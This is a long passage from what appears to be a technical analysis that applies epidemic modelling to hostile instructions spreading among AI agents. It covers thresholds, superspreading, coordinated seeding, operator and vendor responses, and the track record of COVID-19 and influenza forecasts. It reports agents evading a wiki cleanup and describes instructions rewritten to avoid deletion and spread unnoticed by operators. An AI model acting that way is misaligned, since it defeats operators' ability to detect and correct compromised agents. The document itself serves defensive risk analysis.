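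The threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network. Suppose the power is 3, every member has at least three contacts, and the largest hub has about 3√N contacts in a network of N members. Takeoff then requires a T of about 10% with 1,000 members, 5% with a million and 3% with a billion. If everyone had six contacts, roughly the average in these networks, the threshold would be 20%. A limit on the size of hubs also matters. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani recovered the usual threshold in networks where very large numbers of contacts are exponentially rare. Agents probably face such a limit, because each can read and write only so many messages in a round.

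Even without a threshold, an SIR outbreak in a scale-free network tends to stop itself. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* that the outbreak infects the hubs early and leaves them immune. An SIS model lacks this protection because a cleaned hub can catch the condition again.

### Unequal spreading

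Cases can also differ in how many others they infect for reasons unrelated to how easily they were infected. For example, a person may shed more virus than others do, or an agent may write more persuasive messages. Epidemiologists commonly use a 2005 framework, summarised in *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes*, that gives each case its own expected number of new cases. The mean of these expected numbers is R0, and the dispersion parameter, k, measures how unequal they are. With a very large k, all cases have the same expected number, so the actual numbers vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. With a small k, a few cases cause most of the spread.

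The chance q that spread from a single case dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

q = [1 + R0 (1 − q)/k]^(−k)

With an R0 of 3 and Poisson spreading, an outbreak that starts from one case has a 6% chance of dying out (q). With the same R0 but a k of 0.16, meaning that a few cases cause most of the infections, that chance is 76%, mostly because 62% of cases infect nobody, compared with 5% under Poisson spreading.

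Poisson spreading and unequal spreading with a k of 0.16 both give an average of 243 new cases in the fifth generation. But with unequal spreading, only about 24% of outbreaks last that long, and those average about 1,000 new cases in that generation, compared with about 260 for surviving outbreaks under Poisson spreading. A projection that ignores unequal spreading therefore gets the average right but understates the uncertainty.

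An instruction that dies out in every test may still have an R0 above 1. If a researcher plants an instruction with an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16 in three separate populations of agents, there is a 44% chance that it will die out in all three.

Estimates of k for human diseases are low and uncertain. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts it at about 0.1 for the early pandemic, with about 10% of cases causing 80% of transmission. A review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found estimates for the same virus from 0.01 to 0.72. With an R0 of 3, the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out is 98% at the low end of that range and 41% at the high end. A modeller who has not measured how unequally agents spread an instruction cannot say whether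 a single compromised agent is likely to start an outbreak, even if they know R0 exactly.

Once an outbreak is large, differences in how much each case spreads average out, and the final size is about the same as if all cases spread equally. That changes if the heavy spreaders are also easier to infect, as hubs are. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* notes that very sociable people catch a disease early and then stop spreading it, whereas people who are highly infectious for biological reasons may keep appearing among new cases throughout the outbreak. An agent that writes to hundreds of others but reads little would resemble the second group.

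### Unequal susceptibility

In an SIR outbreak, new cases start to decline when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0. The immune share at that point, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 60% if everyone is equally likely to catch and spread the disease.

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, calculated how much differences in age and social activity lower the herd immunity threshold. They divided a population into six age groups, with contact rates based on a survey, and then split each group by activity. Half the people in each group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts, and a quarter had twice as many. At an R0 of 2.5, age differences alone lowered the threshold from 60% to 56%, activity differences alone to 46%, and both together to 43%.

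The threshold falls because infection makes the most active people immune first. When 43% of the model population had been infected, the disease had reached 78% of the most active teenagers but only 15% of the least active people over 60. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and describe the 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate.

Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, use a formula that covers any amount of variation. Suppose one person is x times as susceptible as the average. If the total exposure so far is L, the person has escaped infection with probability exp(−xL), so highly susceptible people leave the susceptible group fastest and the people who remain are harder to infect. If x follows a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed curves, R falls to R0 × s^(1 + CV²) when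 a share s is still susceptible. Without variation it would be R0 × s. Setting R to 1 gives the threshold:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

If people differ in their number of contacts instead, 2CV² replaces CV², because people with many contacts are both easier to infect and more likely to infect others. The table shows the thresholds for an R0 of 2.5.

| Coefficient of variation | People differ in susceptibility | People differ in contacts |
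|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |

These reductions apply only to immunity acquired through infection. Vaccinating people at random would still require 60% coverage with a perfect vaccine, and so would patching agents at random.

The formula had practical consequences in 2020, when some models with large variation put the herd immunity threshold at around 10% to 20%. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an opinion article, cited these estimates. If they were right, cities that had been through a severe first wave were already safe from a second. By early June 2020, the virus had infected an estimated 23% to 30% of people in New York and 13% to 20% in Chicago, but both cities had second waves late that autumn.

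Tkachenko and colleagues explain this by separating lasting differences between people from temporary ones. Someone who goes to several parties in one week is more likely to catch and spread the infection that week, but may stay at home the next month. Both kinds of difference slow the spread during a fast first wave, but the effect of the temporary ones fades as people's habits change.

In one model of these differences, the threshold, or the share of people who must be infected before an epidemic starts to shrink, is 1 − (1/R0)^(1/λ). Here λ measures the combined effect of differences between people and equals 1 when there are none. Estimates of λ were about 4 from the first waves in New York and Chicago, and about 2 from studies of lasting differences in contacts. At an R0 of 2.5, the first value gives a temporary threshold of about 20% and the second a lasting threshold of about 37%.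 New York had passed the temporary threshold but not the lasting one, which is consistent with its quiet summer followed by another wave. Restrictions still in place that summer may also have helped, so the quiet months alone do not confirm the estimate.

They also show how a modeller can arrive at a threshold that is far too low. Estimates of k from superspreading events are between 0.1 and 0.3. If the modeller treats all of that variation as lasting and assumes that the heaviest spreaders are also the easiest to infect, λ is between 7 and 20, and the threshold at an R0 of 2.5 is between 4% and 12%.

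The second waves leave part of the dispute open. Gomes and colleagues fitted their model to deaths in England and Scotland. Their estimates of variation were similar whether they used one wave or two, and were in line with surveys of people's contacts. They limit their thresholds to the virus of early 2020 because later variants had a higher R0. But a good fit is weak evidence here. *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves* (2020) found that several combinations of variation and immunity were consistent with Germany's reported cases. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect of variation "almost impossible to measure or quantify".

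Ignoring differences in susceptibility makes the projected outbreak too large, and guessing at them can easily make it too small. It also matters whether differences between agents are lasting or temporary. An agent keeps the same model and permissions until someone changes them, but its workload and contacts may change daily.

Unequal susceptibility also lowers the long-run share of compromised agents in an SIS model, where nobody becomes immune. Suppose each agent contacts one other agent per round, owners clean 20% of compromised agents per round, and the chance p that a contact with a compromised agent spreads the failure is 0.4 for every agent. R0 is then 2, and half the agents are compromised in the long run. If instead half the agents have a p of 0.8 and the other half cannot be compromised, the average p and R0 stay the same, but only a quarter of the agents are compromised in the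 long run. The early growth of the two outbreaks would look the same.

### Several types of agent

When a population contains distinct types, such as agents with different models or permissions, an R0 measured within one type can be badly misleading. Epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases one case of each type causes in every type. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per generation once the mix of types among cases has settled. Britton and colleagues calculated R0 this way from their 18 combinations of age and activity.

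*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with two types of agent. Networked agents can write to shared files or messages, while more isolated agents work mostly alone but read some of what the networked ones produce. Each entry in the example is the expected number of lasting new compromises that one compromised agent causes before it is removed.

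| Source of the spread | New networked cases | New isolated cases |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An agent causes fewer than one new case within its own type, so an outbreak confined to either type would die out. When the types are connected, 100 compromised networked agents cause 75 networked and 40 isolated cases, or 115 in total. Those cause about 78 networked and 48 isolated cases, or 126, and the next generation has 138. The growth factor settles at 1.092, which is the largest eigenvalue.

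The growth comes from failures spreading back and forth between networked and isolated agents. Without spread back from isolated agents, one networked case leads to an average of four networked cases, counting itself, because 1/(1 − 0.75) is 4. Those four cause 1.6 isolated cases, which grow to about 2.9 through spread among isolated agents. The 2.9 isolated cases cause 1.6 new networked cases, so each round trip turns one networked case into 1.6.

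Matsuoka states this as a general test. Here a and d are the numbers of new cases within each type, and b and c are the numbers across types (this c is a matrix entry, not contacts per cycle). If a and d are both below 1, the outbreak grows when b × c is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). In the example, b × c is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the outbreak grows. In a second version, better isolation and faster removal reduce all four entries and lower the eigenvalue to 0.381.

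A projection that looks only at spread within types is too low. We don't know by how much in practice, because Matsuoka invented the values to illustrate the calculation and says they are "not field estimates". The example is also close enough to the threshold that reducing every entry by 9% would end the growth. The eigenvalue describes only early spread from agent to agent, so it leaves out common-cause failures such as a faulty update.

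### Adoption that takes several exposures

So far, agents have differed, but each has had a fixed chance of adoption per exposure. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) studied what they call complex contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour, such as joining a risky protest or using an unproven technology, only after several others have.

How a network affects spread depends on how many compromised contacts it takes to compromise an agent. In a circle of 1,000 agents, each might be in contact with the two nearest agents on either side. If one compromised contact is always enough, failure spreads from a single agent by two places per round in each direction and reaches everyone in 250 rounds. A few random links across the circle make this much faster, because each one starts a new outbreak somewhere else. If it takes two compromised contacts, failure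 can't spread from a single agent. It can spread from two neighbouring agents, but only by one place per round in each direction, so reaching everyone takes about 500 rounds. The random links hardly help, because the agent at the far end usually has only one compromised contact.

Centola and Macy conclude that long-distance links can slow the spread of behaviours that people adopt only after several exposures, and that this spread depends on the width of the bridge between groups, meaning how many links connect them. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that this conclusion is fragile, because long links speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt a behaviour after fewer exposures than they normally need. Language models can respond differently to the same message on different occasions, so the 2018 model may fit AI agents better.

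Complex contagion also creates a critical mass in a well-mixed population. Suppose each agent receives five messages per round from random agents and adopts a hostile instruction if at least two of them contain it. Each compromised agent has a 20% chance of being cleaned up per round. When 1% of agents are compromised, only about 0.1% of clean agents receive the instruction at least twice in a round, so cleanup outpaces new cases and the instruction disappears. If slightly more than 2% of agents are compromised at the start, new cases outpace cleanup, and the compromised share rises to about 83%.

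In that population R0 is zero, because a single compromised agent never infects anyone, yet a coordinated start can still take over most of the agents. A simple contagion model with p measured from single exposures would underestimate this spread, because it would predict none from any number of seeds. If the researchers had measured p by exposing agents to several compromised colleagues at once, the model would overestimate spread from a single seed. The OpenClaw trials cannot show which description fits agents better, because the repeated attempts on each agent came from the same sender.

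## What changes when people and operators respond to the spread

In every model so far, people and operators carry on as usual while the condition spreads. In a real outbreak, people notice and respond by staying at home or wearing masks, and cases fall. Once the danger seems to have passed, they return to their old habits and cases can rise again. This loop, called behavioural feedback, changes both the size and the shape of an outbreak.

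A forecast can change how people behave and so alter or prevent the outcome it predicts. The epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani, interviewed by Northeastern University, said that it rains whether or not people open their umbrellas, but an epidemic spreads differently if people behave differently. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an SIR outbreak in which people reduced their contacts in response to either current infections or a forecast of the peak. Responding to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. A forecast that was too high could lower the peak further. When people took longer than about ten time units (the average length of an infection in the simulation) to react to current infections, the peak hardly changed.

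### A model in which harm slows the spread

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added one term to a standard epidemic model. Let h be the recent harm, such as deaths per day, and H the level of harm at which people cut transmission by half. Then

R = R0 × s / [1 + (h/H)^n]

where s is the susceptible share and n sets how sharply people respond around H. If H is extremely large, people never respond and the fixed-rate model returns.

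Cases stop growing when R reaches 1. In the SIR model, that happens only after enough people have become immune. Here it can happen while nearly everyone is still susceptible, at a harm level of

h = H × (R0 − 1)^(1/n)

The outbreak settles on a plateau because people relax when deaths are below that level, so cases rise, and take more care when deaths are above it, so cases fall. With an R0 of 3 and an H of 50 deaths per day, the plateau is 100 deaths per day if n is 1 and about 71 if n is 2. If 1% of infections are fatal, 100 deaths per day means 10,000 new infections per day, or 0.1% of a population of 10 million. At that pace it would take nearly two years to reach the herd immunity threshold of 67%.

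When operators notice the spread late, the plateau turns into waves. Suppose there are 100,000 agents, ten are compromised at the start, and R0 is 2. Each compromised agent stays compromised for one round and is then immune. In the two runs with feedback, n is 1 and operators halve transmission when they count 1,000 compromised agents. In one run they act on the current count, and in the other they act on a count that is three rounds old.

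| | Fixed rate | Immediate response | Response three rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised in round 5 | 317 | 242 | 308 |
| Highest number compromised at once | 15,000 (round 12) | 890 (round 12) | 3,000 (round 10) |
| Compromised in round 50 | 0 | 430 | 300 |
| Share ever compromised by round 50 | 80% | 30% | 32% |

When operators respond immediately, the number of compromised agents rises to about 890 and then declines by only about 2% per round. When they respond late, it peaks at 3,000 in round 10, drops below 100 in round 17, and peaks again at about 1,270 in round 25 and 620 in round 40. The waves occur because operators are reacting to earlier numbers of compromised agents. In round 13, for example, they cut transmission by three quarters because of the peak in round 10, although only 770 agents are still compromised.

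The fixed-rate run and the late-response run differ by only 3% in round 5. A modeller who fitted a fixed-rate model to the first five rounds of the late-response run would have little reason to doubt it, but would forecast a peak five times too high.

Weitz and colleagues likewise found that lengthening the time between infection and death made the waves larger. They also tried a version in which people respond to total deaths so far as well as to recent ones. Since that total never falls, people stay careful even when recent deaths drop, and cases decline quickly after the peak.

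Plateaus and waves can also arise without behavioural feedback. *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics* obtains both by modelling a population in which people behave differently from one another and change their behaviour at random from day to day. In the model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), which includes births and deaths, waves appear even when no one is aware of the disease, and awareness only makes them last longer.

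### Evidence from epidemics

People change their behaviour during epidemics, sometimes drastically. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, air travel into Hong Kong fell by as much as 80%, according to *Bursting endemic bubbles in an adaptive network*. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* used time spent watching television as a sign that people were staying at home. Removing this response from the fitted models more than quadrupled the modelled cases by day 41. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* notes that the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa stayed well below projections that included official containment measures but left out spontaneous changes in behaviour.

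People change some of their behaviour before any government order. *A computational cognitive model of behaviors and decisions that modulate pandemic transmission* describes this as the usual pattern in past pandemics. *On the effectiveness of COVID-19 restrictions and lockdowns* cites research finding that consumers in 2020 changed their shopping habits mostly by choice. Mobility data from phones show when people moved less but not why, so they cannot alone separate choice from compliance. The timing matters more than the reason for a forecast, because a modeller who assumes that behaviour changes on the day of a lockdown may put the change too late.

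Mobility data also show that the simplest feedback model is incomplete. If people responded only to recent deaths, they would move around least when deaths peaked. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths and mobility in 17 US states in spring 2020 and found that in most, mobility began to rise before deaths peaked. They could reproduce this pattern by adding fatigue, which gradually weakens people's response, but offered that version only as a proof of concept.

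A forecast that leaves out behaviour change can stay wrong even as more data come in. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, simulated outbreaks with and without behaviour change. Early growth was almost identical, but far fewer people were infected in the end when behaviour changed. When they repeatedly updated the forecasts with new cases, the model with behaviour change corrected its early errors, but the plain SIR model, which leaves out this feedback, kept forecasting poorly.

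Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, looked for this bias by fitting a fixed-rate model and three feedback models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. Each feedback model fitted better than the fixed-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In all 20, the fixed-rate model gave a lower R0 (median difference 1.26) and a larger final size (median difference 3 percentage points) than the feedback model that did best overall.

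A fixed-rate model uses one transmission rate for both the early days, when people behaved normally, and the later weeks, when they were careful. The fitted rate falls between the early and late rates, which makes R0 too low. The model still applies that rate after people have cut their contacts, which makes the final size too large. Nobody knows the true R0 or final size in the 20 places, but Pant and colleagues found the same two errors in simulated outbreaks where they had set the true values. They also proved that, at the same R0, a feedback model of this kind never gives a larger final size than the fixed-rate model.

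The gap of 3 points is small because both models were fitted to the whole first wave, so the fixed-rate model could partly account for the response by fitting a lower R0. A projection made from early growth lacks that later data, and in the example with 100,000 agents it overshoots by about 50 points. The shape of a curve is also not a reliable guide to behaviour. In New York, one of the two places where the fixed-rate model fitted better, people changed their behaviour a great deal, yet deaths rose and fell almost symmetrically.

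A better fit to past data does not guarantee a better forecast. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models on the first COVID-19 wave in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng. The first model took changes in contact from Google's mobility data. The second moved some susceptible people into a cautious group as deaths rose, and the third reduced transmission directly as deaths rose. Each week, the researchers fitted the models to the deaths so far and forecast the next four weeks. They then compared the models' errors with those of a naive baseline that a useful model must beat, which assumed that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure.

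| Model | Median error relative to the baseline | Share of forecasts better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Direct reduction | 0.83 | 58% |

All three models beat the baseline overall, but 30% to 42% of their individual forecasts did not. The mobility model did worse than the baseline in Bogotá, where people had cut their movements early in 2020, before the local outbreak grew. The models also produced different estimates of R0 for Santiago de Chile, 4.2 from the mobility model and below 1.9 from the other two, although all three fitted the deaths reasonably well.

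The comparison covers only the first wave and uses corrected death counts that forecasters in 2020 did not have. The published scores do not include a fixed-rate version of the same model, so they show that feedback models can forecast, but not how much the feedback contributes.

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared a very simple model with and without feedback. They used it to forecast COVID-19 deaths in 53 US states and territories up to 20 weeks ahead, starting from 46 different dates. With feedback, the model did better than the median of the forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Without it, the model did worse than that median and worse than most of the individual models. Rahmandad and colleagues designed their model after the events, which probably makes it look better than it would have at the time.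 *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) also reports better forecasts with feedback than without it, in a smaller test covering four US states.

Feedback also helps explain why a forecast of "no change" is hard to improve on. It pulls R towards 1, and when R is 1, there are about as many cases next week as this week.

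### Whether the response can be estimated in time

The main objection to feedback models is that they need extra numbers, such as H and the delay, which nobody can estimate before people have responded. By the time the response appears in the data, the first peak may have passed, and the forecast is no longer much use.

Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, show that the objection is largely right. They generated 100 artificial epidemics from a feedback model, then tried to recover its settings from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. They could estimate the transmission rate early, but not the strength or delay of the response. The table gives the error in forecasting the following year's deaths, scaled so that the feedback model's error with 60 days of data is 100.

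| Days of data | Fixed-rate model | Feedback model | Feedback model with contact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 89 | 100 | 92 |
| 120 | 193 | 64 | 21 |
| 365 | 64 | 18 | 18 |

After 60 days, the fixed-rate model was slightly better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. After 120 days, its error was three times that of the feedback model. These results are a best case for the feedback model, since the researchers fitted the same model that had produced the data, whereas nobody knows the right form of the response in a real outbreak.

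A fixed-rate model leaves out the feedback, which amounts to assuming that people and operators do not respond to the spread. A forecaster who cannot estimate the response can run the model with weak, medium and strong responses and report how much the results differ. The last column also shows the value of measuring behaviour directly, since using data on people's contacts cut the error after 120 days from 64 to 21.

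### How operators and vendors would respond

None of the four projections for AI agents includes measurements of how quickly operators notice a compromise or what they do next. The rest of this section is therefore an argument from how people run agents, and its figures are illustrative.

With agents, a response can change any quantity in R0 = cp/g. Operators can lower c by disconnecting agents and raise g by resetting them. The company that supplies the AI model can lower p by updating the model to stop following the hostile instruction. A platform that hosts the messages or documents can delete the hostile content, which closes that route for every reader at once.

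Whether the response lasts matters as much as its size. If operators reset agents only while they see trouble, a plateau or repeated waves are likely, because a reset agent can catch the same instruction again. The same pattern is likely when people respond to recent deaths. An update stays in place after the alarm has passed, like precautions that people keep up because of the total number of deaths so far.

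People decide one by one whether to be careful, so their response builds over days or weeks. Owners who each have to reset their own assistant would also respond gradually, as computer owners did when patching their machines during worm outbreaks. A vendor can change every copy of a model with one decision, so the response is faster once it starts, but also more abrupt, because nothing happens until the vendor acts.

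Suppose the same 100,000 agents have an R0 of 2, and the vendor releases an update that stops all spread once it knows of more than 1,000 compromised agents at one time. The outcome then depends heavily on when the vendor notices the compromised agents.

| What the vendor notices | When the update takes effect | Share ever compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Every compromised agent | At once | 2.5% |
| Every compromised agent | Three rounds later | 17% |
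| One in ten | At once | 29% |
| One in twenty | Never | 80% |

In the last row, at most 15,000 agents are compromised at once, so the vendor never knows of more than about 750 and never acts. Unnoticed spread produces no response, so leaving the response out of the fixed-rate model is correct in this case. Unnoticed spread may be a bigger problem with agents than with diseases, because an agent can store a hostile instruction and pass it on without doing anything its owner would notice, while deaths are hard to overlook.

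Even a quick update may miss some agents, because they run on other vendors' models or on old copies that their owners never update. In the OpenClaw projection, R0 is 40 even for the most resistant model. If agents mix evenly, an update that fully protects 90% of them still leaves R at 4, and stopping the spread would require protecting more than 97.5%. A mistake in the update would also cause a common-cause failure, because it would reach every updated copy at once.

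A vendor may also withdraw an update that makes agents refuse ordinary work, and the failure could then spread again from any agents still compromised. *Saddle-node bifurcation of limit cycles in an epidemic model* (2022) examines how epidemics can similarly recur when awareness changes abruptly as infections cross a threshold. According to *Robustness of behaviourally-induced oscillations in epidemic models* (2020), waves are likely when people respond to the number of infections in the whole population, the kind of figure a vendor would watch.

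Operators see mainly their own agents, which may be an advantage. In simulations for *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023), people who responded to infections among their own contacts reduced the epidemic's final size much more than people who responded to the overall infection level, though the peak was about the same. Those close to an outbreak cut their contacts early, before it could spread further. An operator who monitors a team of agents and disconnects it at the first sign of trouble might have the same effect.

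The instruction may also change in response to what operators do. A virus mutates at random, but an attacker can watch what operators delete and rewrite the instruction to avoid deletion. Capable agents might do the same without an attacker, as in one incident where agents evaded the cleanup of a wiki. A rewritten instruction could restore p after an update had lowered it. It could also be harder to notice, which may help it spread more than a higher p would. In the table, the instruction noticed in one agent out of twenty reaches 32 times as many agents as the one noticed every time, although both spread at the same rate.

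## How accurate short-range epidemic forecasts have been

There is a long public record of forecasts and outcomes for human epidemics, but not for the spread of failure among AI agents. Most of the epidemic forecasts cover the next one to four weeks, and many come from the same family of models as the projections for agents.

### How forecasts are graded

A forecast's error is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators compare it with the error of a baseline forecast, which usually assumes no change from the latest week. If a state reported 50 deaths this week, the baseline for next week is 50. If 30 people then die, the baseline is off by 20, and a model that forecast 38 is off by 8.

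Forecasters also give ranges, called prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the actual number, and should be 95% for 95% intervals. If six out of 20 such intervals miss, coverage is 70% and the forecaster was overconfident. But a forecaster can get high coverage just by making the intervals very wide, such as zero to a million deaths.

The interval score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from l to u and an actual number y, it is

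(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, or 0.5 for a 50% interval. If a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and 30 people die, the score is 20 for the width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. Lower scores are better.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the error of the median forecast, m. With K intervals, it is

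WIS = [½ |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × (interval score)] / (K + ½)

The table shows three forecasts with a median of 50 deaths.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 30 die | WIS if 50 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 to 60 | 20 to 90 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Confident | 48 to 52 | 44 to 56 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Single number | none | none | 20 | 0 |

Under the weighted interval score (WIS), a forecast with narrow prediction intervals scores well if its median is right and very badly if it is wrong. Evaluators usually report relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by the baseline's, adjusted for differences in the weeks and places each model forecasts. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

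### Deaths and cases in the United States

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) graded 28 models, including a baseline model, on their forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021.

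Eighteen models beat the baseline, three of them by no more than 2%. The best was the Hub's ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible models and had a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. The worst model scored 3.17. Most models were overconfident. The median model's 95% intervals contained the observed value 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the baseline, and only three models did better than the baseline.

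Forecasts of new cases did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases surged in the winter of 2020 and again with the Delta and Omicron variants. CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, actual cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

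Many models scored worse than the baseline while cases were rising or falling fast, even though the baseline always predicts no change. Lopez and colleagues explain that the baseline did better only because its intervals were wider. The models often predicted the direction correctly, but their intervals for the pace of change were too narrow.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because someone who dies of COVID-19 has usually tested positive weeks earlier. This week's cases therefore help predict next month's deaths. Case forecasters had no such early signal in ordinary public health data.

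Relative to the baseline, case forecasts were also less accurate for small counties than for large ones, and less accurate for states than for the whole country. Chance matters more when numbers are small, so a company forecasting spread among its own few hundred agents would face the same problem.

### Forecasts across many countries

A similar hub in Europe collected forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that the hub's ensemble did better than 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. These scores compare models with one another, so they don't show how often the forecasts beat an assumption of no change. The ensemble's accuracy declined from one to four weeks ahead for cases but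 stayed stable for deaths, so the researchers advise relying more on death forecasts than case forecasts beyond two weeks.

Researchers at Imperial College London published weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from March 2020, using simple models that estimated R from recent deaths and cases. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for 81 countries up to 29 November 2020 with actual deaths. The average error was 0.4 times the actual number of deaths one week ahead and 2.6 times four weeks ahead. At four weeks, two thirds of the forecasts had an error smaller than the actual number, so a few very large misses account for much of the four-week average.

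The Imperial forecasts were usually more accurate than a no-change model when the trend was clear. They had the smaller error in 74% of the weeks when deaths were definitely growing and 77% of the weeks when deaths were definitely falling. When growth was only likely, the no-change model had the smaller error 69% of the time.

The two evaluations measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one for US cases. The Imperial comparison covered deaths and measured only the size of the error, so the no-change model's wide intervals did not improve its score. The researchers also used their own estimates of R to decide which weeks counted as definitely growing. In those weeks, their models had the strongest evidence of a trend, and a forecast of no change was easiest to beat.

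A small percentage error in total deaths can hide a large error in new deaths. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models that covered many countries. Models released in October 2020 had a median error of 7% to 13% in total deaths six weeks later, but those totals include everyone who died before the forecast. If 100,000 people have already died, and a model forecasts 10,000 more deaths when 20,000 occur, its forecast of new deaths is half the true number, but its error in total deaths is only about 8%.

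Friedman and colleagues work at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which produced one of the seven models they compared. That model was one of the two most accurate at twelve weeks. They published their data and code, so others can check the comparison.

### Influenza

CDC has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. Teams now forecast weekly hospital admissions for the current week and up to three weeks ahead. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) scored the ensemble that CDC used in each of the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The relative WIS values below are calculated from the paper's scores for the ensemble and the baseline.

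| Season | Relative WIS, states | Relative WIS, whole country | Ensemble's 95% coverage, states | Baseline's 95% coverage, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's average error for states rose in 2024–25, from a WIS of 43 the season before to 75. It still improved relative to the baseline, whose error rose more, from 57 to 125. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, that season had two peaks and reached more than 50,000 weekly admissions, compared with fewer than 25,000 the year before. Larger swings increase the error of a no-change forecast like the baseline the most, so relative WIS depends on the season as well as on the model.

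The scores also leave out the first weeks of each season, because Frutos and colleagues were testing ensembles that weight models by their recent accuracy, which requires several weeks of earlier forecasts. The first rise in admissions is one of the hardest parts of a season to forecast. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models over the season, but its 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Across the models, coverage was lowest in the week of the peak.

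### Why accuracy falls with time

In the US death forecasts, the error was about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, with errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Cramer and colleagues found that the long forecasts failed mainly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again.

The baseline got worse even faster, with its average WIS rising from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four. Eleven models had a lower average error than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline forecasts no change, so its error grows the longer a trend continues. If deaths grow by 20% a week, a forecast of no change is 17% too low after one week and 52% too low after four. Beating the baseline by more at four weeks therefore doesn't mean that the four-week forecast is good.

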